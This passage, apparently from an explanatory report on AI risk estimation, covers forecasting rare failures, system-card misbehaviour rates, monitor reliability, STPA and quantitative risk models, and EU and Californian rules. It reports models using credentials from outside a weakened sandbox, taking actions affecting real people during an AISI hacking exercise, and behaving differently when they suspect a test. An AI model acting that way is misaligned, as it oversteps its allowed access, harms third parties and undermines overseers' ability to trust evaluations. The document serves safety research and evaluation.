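| Number of requests | Probability for the riskiest request | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a billion | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
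| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

An ordinary test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly find nothing wrong. But the forecast is that among a million users, somebody will probably send a request with a real chance of producing the behaviour.

Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against samples of up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had used to fit the curve. The method predicted when several kinds of behaviour would appear, including instructions for making dangerous chemicals and attempts by the model to gain power. This weakens the claim that rare software behaviour cannot be estimated. Butler and Finelli's argument applies to tests that record only success or failure, and Jones and colleagues had more information than that.

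However, the forecast is reliable only if the curve keeps its shape beyond the range that anyone has checked and the test requests resemble those that real users send. Someone who searches for a harmful request will find one sooner than the forecast implies. Researchers also have to name a behaviour before they can forecast it, so forecasting cannot replace a method such as STPA that searches for causes.

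Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied an even harder version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025). They estimated how often random text would make a small model choose a particular word that it almost never chooses. One method searched for texts that produced the word, then corrected for how rarely such texts would arise by chance. Another extrapolated from the scores the model calculates for each word. Both were more accurate than ordinary sampling, and the search method was the most accurate. But the correction works only because Wu and Hilton defined exactly how likely every text was, and nobody has such a definition for real users' requests.

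### Misbehaviour in a weakened sandbox

Developers now publish misbehaviour rates in system cards, the test reports that accompany new models. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios. The rate was 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5, another recent model, and 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5.

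The fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent is too large to be chance in any test of reasonable size. The gap between 3.1 and 3.3 per cent means very little. Anthropic would need roughly 60,000 independent scenarios for each model to distinguish those rates with 95 per cent confidence.

Unlike the count of misread dials, the test uses scenarios that already contain the hazardous context, a sandbox with a gap in it, so 3.1 per cent is close to the second factor in the formula for the tank. The missing factor is how often that context arises in real use. If 1 task in 1,000 ran in a sandbox with a similar gap, and the scenarios were typical of those tasks, the model would misuse the gap in about 3 tasks in 100,000. A company that checks its sandboxes carefully could have a much lower rate with the same model.

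A learned controller's behaviour can depend heavily on the conditions, as one serious incident shows. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The tests had internet access, which was standard at AISI at the time, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off.

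Nine in 43 is 21 per cent, with a plausible range from about 11 to 35 per cent. That range applies only to further runs of the same exercise under the same conditions, not to office work or even other hacking exercises. But AISI did not need a more accurate rate to stop allowing internet access by default in its cyber tests, which removed part of the hazardous context.

A published rate also includes only detected misbehaviour. AISI used an automated monitor to find cheating in its tests and checked the monitor against examples that people had identified. It still treats the counts as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss cases. If a monitor catches 80 per cent of known examples and finds cheating in 4 per cent of runs, a tester could estimate the true rate at 5 per cent. That estimate would be too low if the model also cheated in ways that the examples did not cover.

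Short tests may miss some behaviour altogether. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behaviour of an earlier model appeared only after Anthropic's staff had begun using it under monitoring. The company was concerned about long tasks on networked computers, which were hard to test thoroughly in a short time.

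### When a model suspects a test

A valve sticks as often on a test bench as in a plant under the same conditions, but software can behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars contained software that detected an emissions test and reduced the exhaust gases during it. Programmers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can learn to detect tests without anyone intending it, and its behaviour may then depend on whether it classifies a situation as real.

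Models now commonly consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases in one test before the release of Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it might be under evaluation. Anthropic looked for a narrower effect in its own tests, using tools that read a model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43 per cent of transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this appeared to influence a real choice. The share was between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models.

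Suspicion of being tested seems to be much rarer in ordinary use. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking*, a blog post about an earlier Claude model, reports unspoken suspicion in 16 per cent of safety tests, 26 per cent of coding tests and less than 1 per cent of normal use. If those figures are roughly right, tests often measure the model in a state that its users seldom encounter.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 3 of 100 test scenarios. If it suspects a test in 50 of them and misbehaves only in the other 50, its rate when it suspects nothing is 3 in 50, or 6 per cent. If it suspects a test in 96 and misbehaves only in the other four, that rate is 3 in 4, or 75 per cent. But if it misbehaves only when it suspects a test, the rate in use could be close to zero. All three cases fit the same test result, so 3 per cent is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the rate in use. More scenarios of the same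 kind would only measure the 3 per cent more precisely.

To narrow the range, developers need to know how a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card hardly estimates the direction or size of this effect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does acknowledge, as one of its limitations, that models may suspect tests more often than the company believes.

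In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's hacking exercise in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

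Test awareness therefore weakens good results more than bad ones. A model that misuses credentials in a test has shown that it can do so, whether or not it recognised the test. But if a model recognised most of 3,000 clean scenarios as tests, an engineer cannot apply the 3/n bound to real use, because the bound assumes that the trials represent the operating profile. Monitoring during use avoids this problem, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

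### New versions and shared errors

A measured error rate applies only to the version of the controller that was tested. Retraining changes the whole network, and an engineer usually cannot tell which old errors remain or which new ones have appeared. The rate fell from 39 to 3.1 per cent between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, but it could also rise by as much between versions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* raises the possibility that models' tendencies will change suddenly as they grow.

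Developers can repeat a short test on every new version, so common errors remain easy to measure, but a long service record is harder to replace. Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 came out about two months apart. To gather 3 billion hours in that time, about 2 million copies would have to run without a break, and the count would start again from zero with the next version. An engineer may reasonably give some weight to the record of earlier versions, but how much depends on how similar the engineer judges the versions to be. GS Yuasa made the same kind of judgement when it decided that its battery cells would behave in an aircraft as they had in industry.

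Retraining can also invalidate the test. If developers train the dial-reading network on the photographs it misread, it will probably read those correctly afterwards, so they need new photographs to find out whether it has become better at reading dials in glare.

Copies of a learned controller have the same weaknesses, as copies of any program do. Suppose 1,000 plants use the same network, and each has one episode of high pressure a year, in which the network fails with probability 1 in 1,000. On average, there will be one failure a year across all the plants. But this average doesn't show how likely the plants are to fail together. If the maker of the dials changes the colour of the needle and the network cannot read the new dials, every plant that fits them may have a failure in the same year.

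The problem is worse when one model checks another. AISI describes it as typical for one advanced AI system to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. Suppose an agent takes an unsafe action in 1 task in 100, and the monitor misses 1 unsafe action in 100 in a general test. If the two err independently, an unsafe action gets through in 1 task in 10,000. But the monitor may run on the same underlying model as the agent, even under a different product name. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that these two products are one model with different safeguards. If the monitor shares the agent's mistaken view of what is safe and so misses half of its unsafe actions, an unsafe action gets through in 1 task in 200, which is 50 times as often. Developers can measure the monitor's miss rate for this agent by testing it on unsafe actions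 the agent has taken.

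## Quantifying STPA findings about frontier AI

Developers can measure how often a model misuses a credential by staging the situation thousands of times. They cannot do this for the outcomes that worry them most, such as losing control of the computers on which they build their next model. Researchers disagree about whether to estimate the probability of such outcomes for frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models. Some use STPA to find scenarios that they think need probabilities, while others carry out an STPA without estimating any.

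### The case for estimates

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has argued at length for quantifying AI risk. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk modelling as building scenarios that lead step by step from a hazard to a harm, together with estimating how likely and how severe each scenario is. They argue that the scenarios are needed for a complete picture of the risk, and the estimates for decisions that trade risks against costs and benefits.

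Touzet and colleagues list STPA among the ways to build scenarios, along with fault trees and event trees. Their example is the release of a language model, where an automated filter approves a request it should refuse and a human overrides it too late. Leveson and Thomas would turn that finding into a requirement. Touzet and colleagues would also ask how often the failure happens and how much harm it does, so that a developer could compare it with other risks and put safeguards where they help most. They do not claim that numbers are more accurate than words, and they warn that people give precise-looking numbers too much weight.

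They also cite Leveson for the view that safety belongs to a whole system, and agree with her that adding up the failure probabilities of separate components is too simple. She distrusts the calculation for that reason, while they see it as a reason to use methods that represent dependence, such as Bayesian networks.

An analysis can also stop between no estimate and a full one. Touzet and colleagues reproduce a scale by Paté-Cornell with six successive levels: naming the hazard, describing the worst case, setting plausible upper limits on the damage, giving a single best estimate, drawing a curve that gives the probability of each size of loss, and drawing a set of curves that shows how far experts disagree. An STPA that ranks its losses by severity reaches the worst-case level.

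Touzet and colleagues also do not want to rely on probabilities alone. They examined nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that each combines probabilities with fixed requirements that apply however unlikely the event. An airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off. The US Navy's submarine safety programme does not accept probabilistic assessments for certification, because nobody can verify them. Engineers must instead produce evidence that others can check, such as measurements of the hull's strength. Touzet and colleagues want similar guarantees for AI risks so severe that their probability "must be zero".

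No guarantee achieves that. A guarantee holds only for the conditions it covers, so showing that an airliner can climb on one engine doesn't show what happens if it loses both. It is hard to list all the relevant conditions for a general-purpose model. Touzet and colleagues add that models sometimes find ways around their rules, and that developers cannot stage a real loss of control to test the safeguards. They therefore call for research into AI systems that engineers can prove safe. They also expect estimates to become less useful at roughly the level of capability where guarantees become necessary, because models may by then be hiding their capabilities in tests. Their proposal therefore still lacks guarantees for the worst risks, and may soon lack good estimates of them too.

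### From expert answers to a risk estimate

Another SaferAI paper explains how to produce the numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk by multiplying how often a chain of events begins, the probability that it runs to the end, and the harm if it does. They have tested the method in depth only on criminals and states using AI for cyberattacks. It has six steps:

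1. Choose the scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and method gave 560 possibilities, from which the researchers select a plausible and varied few.
2. Break each scenario into quantities: the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the probability of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate each quantity for a world without AI, using past records where they exist.
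4. Choose indicators of what a model can do, mainly benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

In the fifth step, experts consider about five levels of difficulty for each quantity. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They answer alone, discuss their reasons, and answer again. One risk model can take them up to a month of part-time work.

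The researchers then turn each expert's answer about a probability into a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible the expert finds each value p between 0 and 1. Its height is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

and its mean is a ÷ (a + b). The numbers a and b also set its width. With a = 2 and b = 38 the mean is 5 per cent, and the expert is 90 per cent confident that the true value lies between about 1 and 12 per cent. With a = 20 and b = 380 the mean is the same, but the range narrows to about 3 to 7 per cent. For quantities that are not probabilities, such as the number of attackers, the researchers use a related curve whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

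The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each round, the computer draws one value from every curve, multiplies the probabilities of the stages that must all succeed, and combines those of alternative routes with the same OR formula that the Bayesian networks for ships use. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the experts are.

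A simulation that varies only the inputs does not show how much losses vary from year to year. Suppose an accident that would cost $10 billion has a probability of 1 per cent a year, so the average loss is $100 million a year. The simulation might put that average between $50 million and $200 million, and no round would come near $10 billion. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total where rare, extreme losses dominate, and recommend modelling those separately. For simplicity, they also leave out the usual allowance for routes to harm that nobody has thought of, so Leveson's objection to incomplete analyses applies to their totals.

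One small experiment tested whether the process catches errors. The researchers altered three of 12 probabilities before a cybersecurity expert reviewed them, and the expert objected to all three. But the test involved only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of records, and the expert's acceptance of the other nine probabilities does not show that they were right.

### Bands a factor of ten wide

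Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, sort likelihoods into bands, most of them a factor of ten wide, because they think exact probabilities would be falsely precise for events without precedent. Their six severity levels run from at least one death or $10 million in damage to at least 500 million deaths. A table combines likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. For example, a scenario that has a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 and would cause between $7 billion and $40 billion in damage has a risk level of 5.

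Assessors first fix a period, such as a year, and break the scenario into steps. For misuse, the simplest version is

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse)

Assessors write down their evidence and assumptions for each estimate. If team members disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and then keep the highest estimate that still seems well justified. The final report gives the highest risk level in each category instead of an average, which could hide a serious scenario among many minor ones.

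Reporting the highest level ignores how risks add up. Suppose 20 independent scenarios each have a probability of 1 in 200 and would each cause $10 billion in damage. Each has a risk level of 5, so the reported level is 5. The chance that at least one happens is about 9.5 per cent, which would be level 6.

The bands are more even than those of the American military matrix, where one level covers a factor of 1,000, but they depend just as much on judgement. Wisakanto and colleagues give everyday examples to help assessors choose a band, but some are in the wrong one. They put a straight flush on the first deal in poker between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and four of a kind in the next band down. The real odds are about 1 in 72,000 for a straight flush and 1 in 4,200 for four of a kind, so the two examples seem to have been swapped, and an assessor who relied on them would be out by a whole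 band. The scale also has no band between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, though neither mistake is hard to correct.

### An STPA that stops before the numbers

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used STPA to study AI agents that write code inside the company that develops them. The company is generic, and they reconstructed it from public documents. They define loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably limit, check, reverse or stop AI's changes to the company's systems in time to prevent serious harm.

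The findings are typical of STPA. In one scenario, staff correctly decide to stop an agent, but the company's approval procedure takes so long that the harm happens before they can act. No component has failed, and testing the model alone would not reveal the problem.

They decline to estimate how likely any of this is. They accept that estimates for cyberattacks have a basis, because a public catalogue divides attacks into standard steps and security companies have decades of records. For loss of control, they say no part of the calculation works. There is no agreed way to divide the path to disaster into steps, and there are no past catastrophes to count. Tests of how inclined a model is to do harm (its propensity), as opposed to how able it is, are too immature to supply the missing inputs.

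These are reasons to think that nobody can make a useful estimate yet, and they leave open whether a probability exists. Carlucci and colleagues also decline to rank their findings, because doing so from public information would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding". They leave the ranking to staff at a developer who have access to its incident records. Those records could show how often safeguards fall behind a new model, but not how often this ends in catastrophe, because the researchers say that has never happened.

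A record of no catastrophes is some evidence about their rate. If developers had used agents internally for a combined 300 years without a catastrophe, the 3/n rule would put the rate below about 1 in 100 a year. But the rule assumes that next year's agents will resemble those in the record, and they are likely to be more capable and have more access.

The disagreement seems to depend more on the type of risk than on the school of thought. Jakub Kryś, who wrote the STPA paper with three others, works at SaferAI and also co-wrote its quantitative study of AI-assisted cyberattacks. So the same researcher can support quantifying one risk and decline to quantify another.

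The type of risk does not fully explain the disagreement, though. Murray and colleagues believe their method also suits loss of control, because those scenarios also have an actor, a series of steps and a measurable harm. They admit that the third step of their method works differently there, since a world without AI has no AI to lose control of. Carlucci and colleagues deny that there is an established series of steps for loss of control. Neither side has much evidence about whether experts could agree on such a series, and won't until someone tries the full method on loss of control.

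Not everyone in Leveson's school would accept the figures for cyberattacks either, because attackers adapt. Touzet and colleagues raise this problem themselves, noting that an attacker's first 100 failures help to shape the next attempt, so the attempts are not independent.

### One finding in three forms

One of the hazards in the STPA paper is that a company's safeguards do not match the capabilities or autonomy of the model it is using. This could happen overnight, when staff start using a new model while the safeguards are still set up for the old one, or slowly, as exceptions to the rules accumulate.

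Carlucci and colleagues reverse the hazard to get the constraint that the safeguards must always match or exceed what the model can do. A second constraint requires the company to detect when they do not, and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to work that the existing ones can cover.

To enforce this, the company needs to know what the model can do, what each safeguard can handle, and who has the authority to restrict the model. Developers can test the model's capabilities and their safeguards, although a model that recognises a test may not show its full abilities. However, Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents specify who can expand a model's use but not who can reduce it, although companies may have settled this internally.

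The constraint requires a definition of "match", but not a probability of catastrophe. Suppose a safeguard stops 95 per cent of the old model's harmful actions in a test and 80 per cent of the new model's. Someone has to decide whether 80 per cent is enough, which means comparing a measured rate with a limit, even if the constraint mentions neither.

To express a finding as a probability band, the assessors must first choose an outcome, because a mismatch can exist for months without causing harm. Suppose they choose a loss of $10 billion within a year. They put the probability of a mismatch between 10% and 100%, the probability that the model then does something seriously harmful between 1% and 10%, and the probability that nobody stops it in time also between 1% and 10%.

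Multiplying the lower ends of the three estimates gives 1 in 100,000, and multiplying the upper ends gives 1 in 100. Each estimate spans a factor of ten, so their product spans a factor of 1,000. That range covers three likelihood bands and risk levels from 3 to 5, and a cautious team would report 5.

Severity can matter more than likelihood here. If the outcome were millions of deaths instead of a $10 billion loss, the same likelihoods would give risk levels of 6 or 7. STPA does not specify which outcome to use. Carlucci and colleagues define losses from the developer's point of view, while Wisakanto and colleagues rate harm to society.

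The table adapts SaferAI's quantitative method to the same $10 billion loss, using invented answers from two experts. Each expert gives a single value, whereas the real method would use a curve.

| Input | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| New models brought into internal use per year | 6 | 6 |
| Probability that safeguards lag behind a new model | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of a seriously harmful action before they catch up | 0.001 | 0.02 |
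| Probability that nobody stops it in time | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Expected catastrophes per year | 0.0003 | 0.03 |

The average of the two results is about 0.015 a year. Averaging the experts' answers to each question before multiplying would give only about 0.009, because it mixes one expert's optimism with the other's pessimism. Murray and colleagues avoid this by using one expert's answers throughout each round of the simulation.

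Expert B's estimate accounts for nearly all of the 0.015 average and is 100 times Expert A's. The expected loss is $3 million a year according to A and $300 million according to B. If a better safeguard would remove the risk for $1 million a year, it would be worth buying by either estimate. If it would cost $50 million a year, it would be worth buying only if B is right, and the average alone doesn't show that the decision depends on this disagreement.

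| Form | Inputs that exist, at least inside a developer | Inputs that are missing or weak |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Capability tests, and tests of each safeguard | A definition of "match", and a publicly named person who can restrict the model |
| Band | Scales for severity and likelihood, and expert judgement | Agreed steps, and any record of serious outcomes to check the judgement against |
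| Number | Counts of new models and of how often safeguards lagged | Agreed steps, reliable tests of propensity, a model of the damage, and past catastrophes |

The constraint has only two gaps, fewer than the band or the number, and a company could fill both by making a decision. But it doesn't help a company decide whether this hazard deserves more money than the other seven in the paper. The band could help if the hazards differed by several risk levels. The number adds little to the band while the experts disagree so widely, although writing out its inputs does show what they disagree about.

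Carlucci and colleagues want companies to collect some numbers, including the time from an alert to an intervention, the volume of AI-written code compared with what reviewers can handle, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Like Leveson's leading indicators, these measurements can show that a safeguard is weakening without anyone having to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

### What 22 experts left unresolved

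In 2026, Jackson and colleagues published the open questions from a workshop of 22 experts on AI risk modelling. The paper's authors come from both sides and include Fillingham and Kryś from the STPA paper, Murray and Papadatos of SaferAI, and Wisakanto. The paper mainly covers the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with some forms of loss of control.

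One unresolved question is how to handle dependence between a risk model's inputs. Five inputs form ten pairs that might be related, and ten inputs form 45. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume that inputs are independent, although an AI that is good at one stage of a task is probably good at the others.

The error can be large. Suppose a harmful outcome requires five steps, and there is an even chance that the AI is capable enough to carry them out. Each step succeeds with probability 0.9 if it is and 0.1 if it is not. Each step then has an overall probability of 0.5, and an analyst who multiplied the five together would get about 3 per cent. The correct answer is half of 0.9⁵ plus half of 0.1⁵, or about 30 per cent.

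An analyst could fix this by adding a node for the AI's capability, but would need to estimate how strongly it affects each step. Jackson and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in these added estimates can cancel the benefit of including them. STPA and related methods can at least show where to look for such dependencies. Carlucci and colleagues point out that one set of company policies governs the developers, the agent, the code review and the monitoring. If pressure to work faster loosens those policies, all the safeguards weaken together, so multiplying their separate failure rates would make the company look safer than it is.

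The workshop did not settle who should supply the estimates either. Few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Forecasters with good records on general questions might help, but nobody knows whether their skill extends to questions this technical. Language models are a cheaper option. Murray and colleagues had one play five cybersecurity specialists, and its estimates closely followed those of one group of human experts but not those of another. This is weak support for using language models, because nobody knows which group was right. Jackson and colleagues also think it is circular to ask AI models how dangerous AI models are, and worry that more capable models could bias their answers strategically.

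Validation is the hardest of these problems. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the catastrophes in these risk models have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Researchers can check whether a result changes much when they vary an input, but a stable result may still be wrong. They can also test parts of a model, for example with uplift studies, in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without it. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before such studies begin, which would be a fair test of the cyber models. Researchers would learn less about loss of control, where there may be no human attacker for the AI to help.

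Participants largely agreed that researchers should build several models of the same risk and compare them. If models with different assumptions rank the safeguards in the same order, a company can use the ranking even when the models' estimates of total risk differ. But matching rankings mean little if the models all depend on the same experts or omit the same scenario. Jackson and colleagues also note that many estimates are in effect lower bounds, which are more useful for comparing safeguards than for checking total risk against a limit.

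### What the European code and Californian law require

Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety rules apply to the most advanced models. According to Jackson and colleagues, signatories must carry out both systemic risk modelling and systemic risk estimation, using "state of the art" methods that the Code does not define. Loss of control is one of the four risks the Code names, along with cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

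A qualitative estimate can satisfy the Code. Its measure on estimation requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but lets them express the result in numbers, bands or words, such as "unlikely, with high impact". An STPA alone would not be enough, because it does not estimate likelihood, even qualitatively. A developer could use STPA's scenarios for the modelling, but would then have to add at least a verbal judgement of how likely each risk is.

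The words "state of the art" could make this stricter over time. If numerical methods became standard for cyberattacks, a developer might struggle to defend a one-word estimate of that risk, even if such an estimate were still acceptable for loss of control. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus yet on what the state of the art is.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including the thresholds they use. They must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. To count as catastrophic, a risk must be one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.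 It must also be "foreseeable and material", but the Act sets no probability for those words.

A qualitative assessment can therefore also satisfy SB 53, which does not require the separate estimate of likelihood that the European code does. A developer could describe the mismatch between safeguards and capabilities as a constraint, with a threshold for when to restrict a model, but its framework might still leave out who has to act. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents do not name who carries out the catastrophic risk assessments, who writes the quarterly summaries, or who has the authority to pause a model. Regulators could ask for those names now, without waiting for researchers to agree on probabilities.
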